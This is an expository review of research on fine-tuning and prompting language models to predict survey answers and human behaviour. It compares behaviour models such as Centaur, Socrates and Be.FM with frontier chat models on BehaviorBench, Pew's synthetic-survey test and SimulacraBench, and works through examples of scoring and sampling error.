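A model can also learn from a group's combined answers, without records of individuals. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 questions from Pew polls and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Republicans and Hindus. During training, the model receives a group's name and a question, and is adjusted to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the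 percentages of the group that chose each option and the model's probabilities for those options.

Suh and colleagues tested four open base models on Pew polls about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. On the General Social Survey, training Llama 3 70B, the largest model, reduced the distance between its predicted distribution of answers and the human one from 0.160 to 0.096. The distance was 0.208 for a uniform guess and 0.033 for resampled human answers.

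The models also learned something about the groups themselves. Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on only two of the six education levels, but its predictions for all six tended to get worse the further the level named in the prompt was from the correct one. Its predictions before fine-tuning showed no such pattern. For groups left out of training, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between the original predictions and the resampling limit, compared with 47% for groups included in training.

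When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on individual answers in the right proportions, its distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.173 to 0.107. Training on the full percentages reduced it to 0.106, while training on just each group's most common answer only reduced it to 0.163. Imitating individuals, as Socrates does, therefore seems to be a good way to learn a distribution. But starting from an assistant may have made Socrates less accurate. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat version of Llama 2 did worse than the fine-tuned base model, scoring 0.148 compared with 0.121.

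Training on more questions also improved predictions. A quarter of SubPOP gave about three-quarters of the improvement, and the rest added steadily to it. Since Socrates gained little from more participants, new datasets should probably add questions and studies before adding more people to existing ones.

Both models learn one question at a time, so they can get the percentages right for every question and still simulate people whose answers don't fit together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that models trained on whole questionnaires captured the relationships between answers better but usually matched each question's percentages less closely.

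### Survey answers, laboratory choices and real behaviour

Survey answers are plentiful and cover almost any topic, but they record what people say rather than what they do. One question in SocSci210 asks people to rate their first reaction to a $40,000 electric car. A model could predict these ratings perfectly without being able to predict who would buy the car. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that the gap between what people say and what they do widens when acting requires a sacrifice.

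Laboratory experiments such as those used to train Centaur record choices, sometimes with real money at stake. But behaviour in laboratory games is only moderately related to behaviour outside the laboratory, according to the same paper. Oh and Gobet also warn that nobody has tested whether models trained on Psych-101 can predict outcomes more extreme than those in the dataset.

Training on a mixture of sources may improve predictions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on economic games, personality surveys and research abstracts. The models' match to distributions of human responses improved by 46% to 63%, and their individual predictions improved by 4% to 12%. The test data came from the same kinds of source, so it is unclear how well the gains would carry over to other tasks.

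Records of real behaviour show what people did, not just what they said they would do, and they include people who lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared a Claude-based simulator with 374 real sales conversations. The simulated customers closely matched the real ones who eventually bought, but showed more interest than the real ones who didn't. Simile's purchase data are private.

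The best public test of training on real behaviour gave disappointing results. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. Official records showed who got vaccinated. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on other vaccination experiments and surveys, on a pilot containing a fifth of the trial's own data, or on both.

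In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the people held out for testing. The models trained on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Those trained on the pilot predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's own result of 1.6. Across all five Swedish treatments, the models trained on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting no effect at all. The trial gives no evidence that these models learned anything beyond the pilot, but it can't rule this out because the effects are small and the human estimates are noisy.

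The pilot did help the models predict which Swedes would get vaccinated. Their squared error was 15% to 17% lower than it would have been if everyone in a treatment group had been given the same probability. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did equally well.

Behavioural data could still be useful for training. The other studies recorded behaviour for only two cash incentives, and a labelling error made one of them appear to reduce vaccination, so a model couldn't learn from them how payments affect behaviour. Learning that would require records of many different interventions. SocSci210 provides these for survey answers, but hardly any public dataset does so for behaviour.

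### Why tests should hold out whole studies

Batistoni and colleagues also found that models trained on the pilot in Ghana memorised which villages had high vaccination rates. The prompts named each participant's village, and rates differed greatly between villages. When the models were tested on different villages, the predicted and real rates correlated at only 0.17 to 0.45. Testing them on other people from the same villages would have made them look very accurate.

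Splitting participants at random into training and test sets creates the same problem in a survey experiment. The training data includes thousands of answers to the exact question in the test, so the model can score well by reproducing them. This is a fair test for someone who has run a small pilot and wants to predict the full results, but it gives little evidence of how well the model would predict answers to a new question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model by Kim and Lee, fine-tuned on the General Social Survey, that predicted missing answers well but did worse on questions never asked in the survey.

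Splitting by study is much better, but different studies can still share questions. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the wording of their training and test questions. The original model may also have been trained on text about the test study before fine-tuning, a problem that Hullman and colleagues raise for simulations in general. For example, without fine-tuning on the Swedish trial, GPT-4o estimated the effect of the payment at 4.2 points. This matches the published result rather than the 4.7 points in the held-out data, which suggests that GPT-4o may have memorised it.

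The safest test uses answers that didn't exist when the model was trained. For example, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions* (2026) fine-tunes versions of GPT-4.1 on a survey's 2024 or 2025 respondents, then uses these models to predict answers to new questions in 2026.

### Would the gain hold against current models?

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and its successors are much better at predicting how groups answer surveys. Kolluri and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer as one person at a time. Socrates's lead of 6% to 13% might disappear if GPT-4o were instead asked what percentage of people would give each answer. In BehaviorBench, which the next section covers, Socrates matched the spread of personality answers better than 2026 frontier models when given only demographics, but predicted individuals less accurately.

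Results from a newer behaviour model, Chiron, suggest that this kind of training can still help. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 published experiments. Most of the experiments had no public individual data, so the researchers created artificial participants whose answers matched the published averages and spreads. On 15 new experiments, Chiron's error in predicting distributions was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the original Qwen and for the frontier models in the test, which were Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Sol.

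Chiron also predicted individuals better, but its lead was much smaller on less familiar questions. For new people in the 25 areas it had trained on, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the best of the other models. In four areas left out of that training, the figures were 39% and 37%. Those areas weren't completely new to Chiron, because its training in measuring personality seems to have included three of the four questionnaires.

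The frontier models in this test also had to simulate experiments one participant at a time. Chiron's lead on distributions therefore shows that a behaviour model can still produce more realistic individual respondents than a current assistant, but the same assistant might match or beat Chiron if asked for percentages.

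## BehaviorBench: frontier models against behaviour models

The Socrates and Chiron papers compare their own models with a few chat models. In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues test 20 models, including behaviour models from several teams, on the same 12 tasks. The leading chat models are clearly better than the behaviour models at predicting individuals. The results are much closer for predicting distributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first, and Centaur, a behaviour model built on a chat model from 2024, comes second.

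### Games, personality questions and research papers

The data come from three sources. MobLab, an online platform for economic games, supplied 12,685 decisions by 6,279 people. A public personality test supplied 6,000 answers from 1,886 people, who rated themselves from 1 to 5 on 50 statements. The third source is the titles and abstracts of papers published in 2025 in the *American Economic Review* and *Nature Human Behaviour*.

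In nine of the tasks, the model has to predict something about people:

- **Moves in games:** a player's first move with no information about them, their next move from their earlier ones, or their first move from what they did in other games.
- **Answers to the personality test:** an answer from the person's demographics, their next answer from the earlier ones, or one missing answer from the others. (The paper's text says that the last task shows the model 49 other answers, but its prompt template shows only nine.)
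- **Traits:** a personality score from demographics, one personality score from the other four, or the person's age from all five.

Huang and colleagues score individual predictions by accuracy or mean absolute error. They also measure the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human distributions. The first task has no individual score, because the model receives no information about the player.

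The other three tasks don't involve predicting anybody. The model has to win a guessing game, fill in missing parts of a research summary, and answer 124 questions from the International Economics Olympiad. Huang and colleagues still class these as individual-level tasks, so a model that is good at economics would place higher in the individual ranking.

### The rankings, and what changed after June

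For each task, a model's score is the share of the other 19 models that it beats. The two rankings average these scores separately, one over the individual tasks and the other over the distributional tasks.

| Model | Rank for individuals | Rank for distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 |

Under this method, a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and a model's rank can change when other models are added or removed. This matters because the paper's June 2026 version had a different winner. Two models the researchers had fine-tuned, Be.FM-1.5-4B and Be.FM-1.5-70B, took the first two places for distributions, and the larger one came third for individuals.

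The current version leaves the Be.FM models out of the ranking and reports the fine-tuning as a separate experiment. It also adds newer chat models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The remaining behaviour models are Centaur, four versions of Socrates, and OSim-8B, a model trained to simulate users in conversation.

Leaving Be.FM-1.5 out makes the ranking fairer, because Huang and colleagues had trained it on 11 of the 12 tasks, using other people's answers and moves. The other models had not been trained on these tasks in the same way. Be.FM-1.5's first place in June therefore showed that it could predict new people in games and on a questionnaire it had been trained on.

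Gemini's lead over Centaur depends on how much information it gets about each person. The table gives the Wasserstein distances reported for both models in the June version. Game moves are on a scale from 0 to 100, answers from 1 to 5 and personality scores from 10 to 50.

| What the model predicts | From what | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | nothing | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| Answer | demographics | 0.75 | 0.43 |
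| Personality score | demographics | 4.38 | 3.23 |
| Next move | earlier moves | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| First move | moves in other games | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Next answer | earlier answers | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Missing answer | other answers | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Personality score | four other scores | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| Age | five personality scores | 1.67 | 5.18 |

Centaur is closer than Gemini to the human distribution in all three tasks that supply only demographics or nothing about the person. Gemini is closer in five of the six tasks that supply a person's own moves, answers or scores, probably because these details vary from person to person and so make its predictions vary too. Park and colleagues similarly found that interviews and survey answers widened the spread of Claude Opus 5.5's predictions.

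Even Centaur has room to improve. Its distance in the demographics task is 0.43, compared with 0.26 from resampling the human answers. That lower limit is fairly high because the 1,000 answers are spread over 50 questions, with only about 20 people per question.

### How well the models predict individuals

The individual scores are low for every model. The best model correctly predicts 32.4% of answers to the personality questions from a person's demographics alone, and Centaur predicts 24.7%. Random guessing would get 20%. When the models also see some of that person's other answers, the best score rises to 49.0% and Centaur's to 36.1%.

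The gap with demographics alone could arise even if no model knew anything about individuals. Suppose 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 20% of people choose options 1 to 5. The table compares three simulators that assign answers regardless of who the person is. The first always gives the most common answer. The second gives the options 0%, 10%, 35%, 50% and 5% of the time, and the third gives them 2%, 13%, 25%, 33% and 27% of the time.

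| Simulator | Error in the average | Spread, as a share of the human one | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0.5 | 0 | 35% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right average, too narrow | 0 | 0.66 | 29% | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Slightly wrong average, realistic spread | 0.2 | 0.95 | 25% | 1.21 | 0.20 |

The second simulator predicts individuals better than the third only because its guesses stay near the middle of the distribution. Centaur's 24.7% is about what the third simulator would score, and a rule that always gives the most common answer could plausibly score higher than the best model's 32.4%. BehaviorBench doesn't include such a rule in its ranking, so it can't show whether any of the models gets useful information from demographics.

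The scores for models given a person's other answers are better evidence that the chat models can predict individuals, because Gemini makes better use of those answers than Centaur does. In the June results, Gemini's accuracy rises from 30.5% when it is given demographics to 48.5% when it is given other answers, while Centaur's rises by only 11 points.

An earlier test shows that average error can hide a small advantage for behaviour models. *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the first Be.FM models, which several of the same researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1. When the larger model predicted personality scores from demographics, its average error was 7.27 points, slightly worse than Llama's 7.05. But its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.128 with people's real scores, compared with 0.029 for both Llama and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning had made it slightly better at ranking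 people, though a correlation that low has hardly any practical use.

### A better average with too little variety

Huang and colleagues also compare the spread of each model's predictions with the human spread. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.53 to 0.70 times the human value for the leading general-purpose models and 0.93 times for Centaur. However, the general-purpose models predict the population average more accurately.

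These two results are compatible because a simulator can match the average and still get the spread wrong, as in the second row of the last table. That simulator is the better choice for someone who needs only the average self-rating, but the third is better for estimating how many people will choose 1 or 5, since the second never predicts a 1 and predicts a quarter of the real number of 5s. The Wasserstein distance counts errors in both the average and the spread, so a chat model with an excellent average can still score worse than Centaur on distributions.

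*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds the same combination in the Columbia twins. Across 133 questions, the twins' average answers correlated at 0.774 with people's average answers, but the twins revealed little about how individuals differ. The paper finds the same pattern in a model fine-tuned on the dataset used to train Socrates, so training on human answers doesn't automatically fix the weakness on individual differences.

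### Fifty dollars every time

The loss of variety is easiest to see in the games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. In June, seven of the eight chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the same Wasserstein distance from the human players, 25.8. They almost certainly gave the same answer in every run, presumably an even split. Seven of the eight also had identical distances in a game where players choose how many of 100 boxes to open when one contains a bomb.

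The prompt explains much of this. It includes the line "You are a player who is playing an economics game" and calls for one choice, without mentioning a human player. Every run in the first-move task has the same instructions. As with the Psych-201 transcripts, a chat model may take this as a question about what it would do itself, and nothing in the prompt would lead it to answer differently on the next run. A model trained to continue records of human play is more likely to treat the same text as the start of such a record.

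In June, Huang and colleagues wrote that the scores they reported are a lower bound on what each model can do, because they used fixed prompts. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that varying the instructions across simulated players could produce the full range of human behaviour. Asking for percentages, which helped chat models with surveys, might also help here. The range of 0.53 to 0.70 therefore describes chat models that answer as one person at a time, and understates what they know about a population.

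Differences between players can still matter in a simulation with several rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people and models in a game about companies racing to develop AI. It sorted 341 human players into four types. A cautious type made up 39% of the players, and a more aggressive type that responded to the other player made up 50%. Several models chose nearly the same action every time, so a simulation built from one of them would leave out most of the ways people play.

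### Guessing and winning

BehaviorBench also includes the game of guessing two-thirds of the average. Here a model's first guess shows how far it expects other people to reason. These are the distances from human first guesses in the June version:

| Model | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6 |
| Centaur | 15.7 |
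| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 |
| Socrates (8B, imitation) | 10.2 |

A simulator that always guessed 0 would have been 36.7 away from Nagel's players. MobLab's players were different people, but GPT-5.4's score is what you would expect if it usually guessed at or near the equilibrium. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, was closer to people.

Most of this problem disappears when the prompt includes the group's earlier rounds. GPT-5.4's distance then falls to 9.4, and its average error for individual players is 11.2, compared with 15.5 for Centaur. Frontier models can therefore adjust their predictions to human players, although some start from wrong assumptions about how people think.

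In a separate task, the models play against recorded human players. GPT-5.4 won 8% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won 17%. The two Be.FM-1.5 models won about half of their games, but they had direct practice at the task because Huang and colleagues had trained them on the numbers that would have won in other groups. Still, the result shows that a model that has learned what human opponents do can play much better than models that reason far better.

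### A tuned model and its starting point

Centaur and Claude Opus 5 differ in age, size and general ability, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training on human behaviour. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. Huang and colleagues make this comparison for Be.FM-1.5, which they built from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The training data contains 649,394 examples. (The June version gives 826,064 because it counts one task's examples three times.) No person in the training data appears in the test. The gains in the last section, 46% to 63% on distributions and only 4% to 12% on individual-level tasks, are averages, and the gains vary widely between tasks. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model. Individual scores are accuracy for answers and average error for everything else.

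| Task | Llama, individuals | Fine-tuned, individuals | Llama, distance | Fine-tuned, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, from demographics | 28.4% | 28.6% | 1.02 | 0.44 |
| Next answer, from earlier ones | 37.7% | 40.4% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Missing answer, from others | 43.9% | 44.9% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Next move, from earlier ones | 27.0 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| First move, from other games | 26.4 | 27.8 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
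| Personality, from demographics | 6.9 | 7.2 | 5.18 | 2.30 |

The reported gain in predicting individuals across the first five tasks is 7.6%. Almost all of it comes from predicting a player's next move, where the error fell by a third. The average gain on the other four is about 1%. So for this model, fine-tuning greatly improved the predicted distributions but barely changed the accuracy of individual predictions on most tasks.

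The smaller model improved more at predicting individuals because it started from a lower accuracy. Its accuracy with demographics rose from 24.3% to 28.4%, almost the same as the larger model's. After both were trained on the same human data, 17 times as many parameters made little difference on the questionnaire.

Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the breadth of their training data, which they chose to help the model generalise instead of specialising in one task. They present the result as evidence that a model can get better at predicting individuals and distributions at once. The first Be.FM models are some evidence that breadth helps, because they trained on fewer tasks and were much worse at predicting individuals. The larger one correctly predicted 22.3% of answers from demographics and 34.1% of missing answers. But the tasks added later included some that BehaviorBench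 tests, so practice at those tasks could explain the improvement just as well as breadth.

The larger gain on distributions is less surprising, since imitation training also helped Socrates most there. A model can predict individuals better only if the prompt contains information that distinguishes them, and age, sex and race are weak predictors of personality.

Huang and colleagues left one game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, out of the fine-tuning. When predicting a player's next move in it, the larger fine-tuned model was wrong 30.9% of the time, compared with 53.6% for Llama, the model it started from, so what it had learned carried over to a new game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best chat model, was wrong only 23.4% of the time without any such training.

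Fine-tuning also damaged the smaller model's reasoning. Its score on the economics questions fell from 73.9% to 53.3%, and its score on those that required several steps fell from 81.0% to 27.8%. Most of its training examples had very short answers, and it stopped writing out any steps. The larger model's score on the economics questions rose from 65.8% to 73.0%.

### What the ranking leaves open

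The behaviour models in the ranking are at a disadvantage because Centaur and the Socrates models are all built on models from 2024, and the Socrates models are also small. The ranking doesn't include the models they were made from, so the closest comparison for Centaur is Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model of the same size and family. Llama predicts individual answers from demographics better than Centaur (28.4% against 24.7%) but predicts distributions worse (1.02 against 0.43), so the general pattern doesn't depend on the chat model being much larger.

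Some of the behaviour models can no longer answer in the required format. The two Socrates models trained by imitation gave no usable answer in the prisoner's dilemma, where they had to choose a word instead of a number. Huang and colleagues counted all these predictions as wrong and gave the models the worst distance recorded for that game. The same two models scored 0% on the economics questions, which is worse than guessing and presumably also due to a format problem.

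This penalty is fair for a model meant for any task, but it doesn't measure how well the model understands people. Without the prisoner's dilemma, the average distance for first moves is 11.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Socrates and 22.1 for Gemini. With the penalty, the figures are 16.3 and 21.3.

A newer behaviour model, Chiron, might do better on individuals too. Ye and colleagues report that it predicted individuals up to 28.4% more accurately than frontier models. Chiron isn't in BehaviorBench, and most of its lead was on subjects it had trained on, so the two results don't contradict each other.

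BehaviorBench's only survey is a personality test, so it gives no direct evidence about predicting politics or purchases. Two other papers cover spending and shopping. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) used the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's questions about consumer spending. Specialised decision models matched the spread of people's answers better than nine language models did. They were significantly better at reproducing the typical answer in six comparisons and significantly worse in seven, with no clear difference in the other 23. This resembles BehaviorBench's result for distributions, although two of the language models fitted both the spread and the typical answer well.

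*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites ShopCART, a small behaviour model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on click records, it predicted individual shoppers' next actions better than prompted frontier models, probably because click records contain habits that web text rarely describes. The paper also cites a warning that models trained on such records can mistake correlation for cause. For example, a model might learn that people who see a discount buy more, when the shop had shown the discount mainly to people who were already likely to buy.

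## From the general public to small and hard-to-reach groups

Park's lowest figures for frontier chat models, 20 to 30%, were for niche populations. Other researchers' tests also show that chat models usually predict particular groups less accurately than the public as a whole. Assuming that a group answers like everyone else is often more accurate than using the model. The size of the drop is harder to determine, partly because small surveys make any simulator look worse than it is.

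### Pew's test of synthetic surveys

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether AI can reproduce the results of large opinion polls. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, gave AI models profile information and had them answer as digital twins. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

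Smith and colleagues' chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins typically exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

Both errors can have the same cause. Suppose a simulator is given only each person's group and always gives the answer that is more likely in that group. The table shows what happens to support for two policies.

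| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, real support | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| First policy, simulated | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Second policy, real support | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
| Second policy, simulated | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Every simulated group is unanimous, so the gap between groups grows if their majorities disagree and disappears if they agree. More detailed profiles should weaken this effect, because the details vary within each group.

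Republicans are not a small group, so a shortage of people to survey can't explain the errors for them. Exaggeration could explain those errors, since it causes the largest errors for groups whose views are far from the average.

Pew has an interest in the outcome. Two days before the study came out, Deane (2026) wrote in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

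Recent events are a harder test because a model may have finished training before they happened. Pew examined "timely and topical" questions separately. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, published *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, in which Morris, Leff and Enns describe four experiments that copied popular industry methods. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Bigger models and more data did not help.

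The two accurate results came from questions that pollsters ask constantly, so a model could have learned the usual answers from published polls. The 12.8-point figure is the worst case, and a company that sells human surveys has a reason to emphasise it. In another Verasight study, *"Synthetic samples" fail to replicate human response patterns*, Morris and Leff reduced one possible source of bias by inviting other researchers to submit the questions. They compared 2,000 American adults with a matched synthetic sample and again reached a negative conclusion about synthetic samples, for both political and non-political questions.

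### When the survey average is a better guess

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) tested more broadly how well models represent particular groups. It compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models received persona prompts for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

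The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Losing to the survey average doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows nothing about groups. Suppose that $m$ is the overall result and a group's real result is $m + g$. A model may get the overall level wrong by $b$ and multiply the group's difference by $k$, so that it predicts $m + b + kg$. Its error is then

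$$b + (k-1)g$$

The survey average comes from the real survey, so it has no error in the overall level and is wrong only by the size of $g$. In the next table, 60% of the public supports a policy, as do 56% of group A and 64% of group B.

| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average for both | 60% | 60% | 4 points |
| Right difference, level too low | 50% | 58% | 6 points |
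| Right level, difference doubled | 52% | 68% | 4 points |
| Level too low and difference doubled | 46% | 62% | 6 points |

The second prediction gets the difference between the groups exactly right but still loses. The third shows that doubling every difference is as bad as ignoring the groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues found roughly that degree of exaggeration when assistants answered as one person at a time. In the last row, the two errors add up for group A and partly cancel for group B, so the model is off by 10 points for group A and 2 for group B. A simulator can therefore look strongly biased against a group because a general error happens to point the same way as its exaggeration.

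Bang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error. For 113 questions from the polls of late 2026, they first used the real overall result as the prediction for each party's supporters. This was only as accurate as polling 11 of those supporters, which means a typical error of about 15 points on a question that splits people 60/40. They then added the difference that a model predicted between the party's supporters and the public. When GPT and Claude models estimated the percentages for supporters and the public in separate prompts, the combined prediction was as accurate as polling 14 to 65 supporters. It was even more accurate when the models estimated both in the same prompt, because errors that affect both estimates cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

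So these models do provide useful information about how party supporters differ. Ratto's groups were a harder test because demographic groups tend to differ less from the average than party supporters do. For twenty demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, Bang and colleagues found that using the overall result as the estimate for each group was as accurate as surveying 36 of its members, with a typical error of about 8 points. When the real differences are that small, even a modest error in a model's overall level is enough to make its group estimates less accurate than the average.

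Other parts of Ratto's results are worse for the models, which rarely predicted correctly which groups differed most. Shrinking or stretching the predicted differences would not fix that. The models also exaggerated differences on some topics and compressed them on others, as the simulator in the first table would.

On some questions about access to services and other experiences, the models erased differences between groups, which is a risk for policy. If 90% of the public can easily see a doctor but only 70% of people on low incomes can, a simulator that predicts 90% for every group is right about the public as a whole but overestimates access for the people a new clinic would be meant to help. Ratto warns that such simulations can cause harm when organisations use them to design policy or give advice on health and employment.

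The three models also distorted groups in different ways, sometimes on the same question. But Bang and colleagues found that for whole populations, leading models were nearly always wrong in the same direction. Disagreement between models might therefore be a useful sign that their predictions about a group are unreliable.

Earlier studies disagree on how well models represent groups. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers, of which 29% came to a positive conclusion. A newer review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), concludes that accuracy varies with the demographic group, country and aspect of culture. It also describes a study in which models predicted overall percentages on several Pew surveys better than historical averages did, but got differences between parties wrong.

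### Why small groups are harder to predict

Models learn from text, and there is less of it by or about small groups. Ziems and colleagues found this for countries such as Myanmar, and it presumably also applies to small religious communities or rare occupations. Outsiders also write much of the text about minorities, a problem Anthis and colleagues raised about race. If a model has little other information about a group, it may rely on what people commonly associate with the group's name.

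Real information about a person can reduce this reliance on labels, but only if it is relevant to the question. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested models on two surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity, and gave them each person's answers to other questions from the same survey. It warns that these answers may be less informative about questions from later surveys, or questions nobody has asked before. The profile may then have more influence, so models could rely on labels more in practice than in the test.

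Researchers also have few human answers to check a simulator against for small groups. *Necessary for What?* examines only differences that the surveys can support, which excludes many comparisons between small groups or people with a particular combination of characteristics. Its data record one religion per person and the first ethnic origin they mentioned, so someone with two ethnic backgrounds counts under only one. Pollsters can recruit extra people from small groups. Pew Research Center (2026) says it did this in some years to improve its panel's data on groups such as Hispanic, Black and Asian adults.

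A model's apparent accuracy in predicting a group also depends on how varied the group's answers are. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 39 older models whose answers tended to be spread evenly over the options. Whatever data they had trained on, the models tended to match a group more closely when its answers were also evenly spread.

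For example, suppose one group splits 55/45 on a question and another splits 80/20. A model that predicts 50/50 for both is off by 5 points for the first group and 30 for the second. A model that predicts the majority answer for everyone is off by 45 and 20. The first model therefore appears to represent the divided group better, and the second the more united one, though neither has any information about the groups that would justify that conclusion.

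### What sampling error does to the scores

A survey of a small group can also be wrong. If $n$ people chosen at random answer a yes/no question and a share $p$ of the whole group would say yes, the survey's typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A researcher who compares a simulator with the survey sees both the simulator's error and the survey's. On average, their squares add up:

$$\text{apparent error}^2 = \text{simulator's error}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

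The table applies this to a group that is evenly divided.

| People surveyed | Survey's 95% margin of error | Apparent error of a perfect simulator | Apparent error of a simulator that is 5 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 7.1 points | 8.7 points |

A perfect simulator tested against a survey of 50 people appears less accurate than one that is 5 points off and tested against a survey of 1,000, because the smaller survey has more sampling error. Real polls usually have somewhat larger margins of error than these examples, because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population.

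Sampling error has a larger effect when a report highlights the worst group. If a researcher checks a perfect simulator against 20 groups of 50 people, the largest apparent error will typically be about 15 points. A report that a simulator was off by "up to 15 points" for such groups would therefore not be evidence against it.

Sampling error doesn't explain Ratto's main finding, though. On average, random error in a group's survey result adds as much to the model's squared error as to that of almost any rival prediction. The survey average has a slight advantage because it includes the group's own answers, but this hardly matters for a small group. Sampling error could affect the comparison between groups more, since some of the disadvantaged groups are small. It can't explain much of Pew's result for Republicans, because a national poll normally includes many of them.

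The simplest remedy is to subtract the expected sampling error, as Bang and colleagues did when they analysed groups. The smallest group in their General Social Survey data had the equivalent of 268 respondents, so sampling error would typically be about 3 percentage points on an evenly split question.

### SimulacraBench: refugees, parents and job seekers

Organisations are often most interested in simulating people who are difficult to survey, such as refugees. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to test how well AI models can do this. It uses three surveys from the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR), the UN children's fund (UNICEF) and the World Bank, with about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries. The surveys are unpublished, so models can't have memorised the answers.

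| | UNHCR | UNICEF | World Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Syrian refugee households | Adults in ten countries | Job seekers, mostly in South Africa |
| Subject | Household survey in four countries of asylum | Religious influence and vaccination | Skills assessment |
| Respondents | 10,300 | 19,800 | 6,900 |
| Answers the model always sees | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| Answers it has to predict | 213 | 12 | 76 |

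Competitors never see the real respondents' data. They receive the wording of the questions, the permitted answers and a program that generates practice data with made-up patterns. They then submit code, which the organisers run on the real data without an internet connection. Competitors receive one score and the running time.

The score is based on the probabilities that a model gives to people's real answers, as with negative log-likelihood. The organisers scale it so that a perfect prediction scores 1 and the "crowd marginal", which predicts the same overall percentages for everyone, scores 0. A formula with these properties is

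$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{model}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{crowd}}}$$

On a question that divides people 60/40, the crowd's negative log-likelihood is 0.67. A model that gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer each person actually gave would have a skill of 0.47. The overconfident simulator from the tram example, which gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 for everyone, would have a skill of −1.75.

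A score of zero is hard to achieve because the crowd marginal, like the survey average in Ratto's study, comes from real answers. A model could score below zero and still predict some of the differences between refugees.

The rules also limit what the competition can add to the comparison between chat models and behaviour models. The code runs without an internet connection, so it can't call Claude, GPT or Gemini. Entrants have to use models they can download, which could include an open assistant or a behaviour model trained on other surveys. Comparing those two would be a useful test of whether training on human answers carries over to unfamiliar populations, but the single score won't show which countries or groups a model predicted badly. Development submissions closed on 13 November 2026, and the final scores should show whether any entry beat the crowd marginal.

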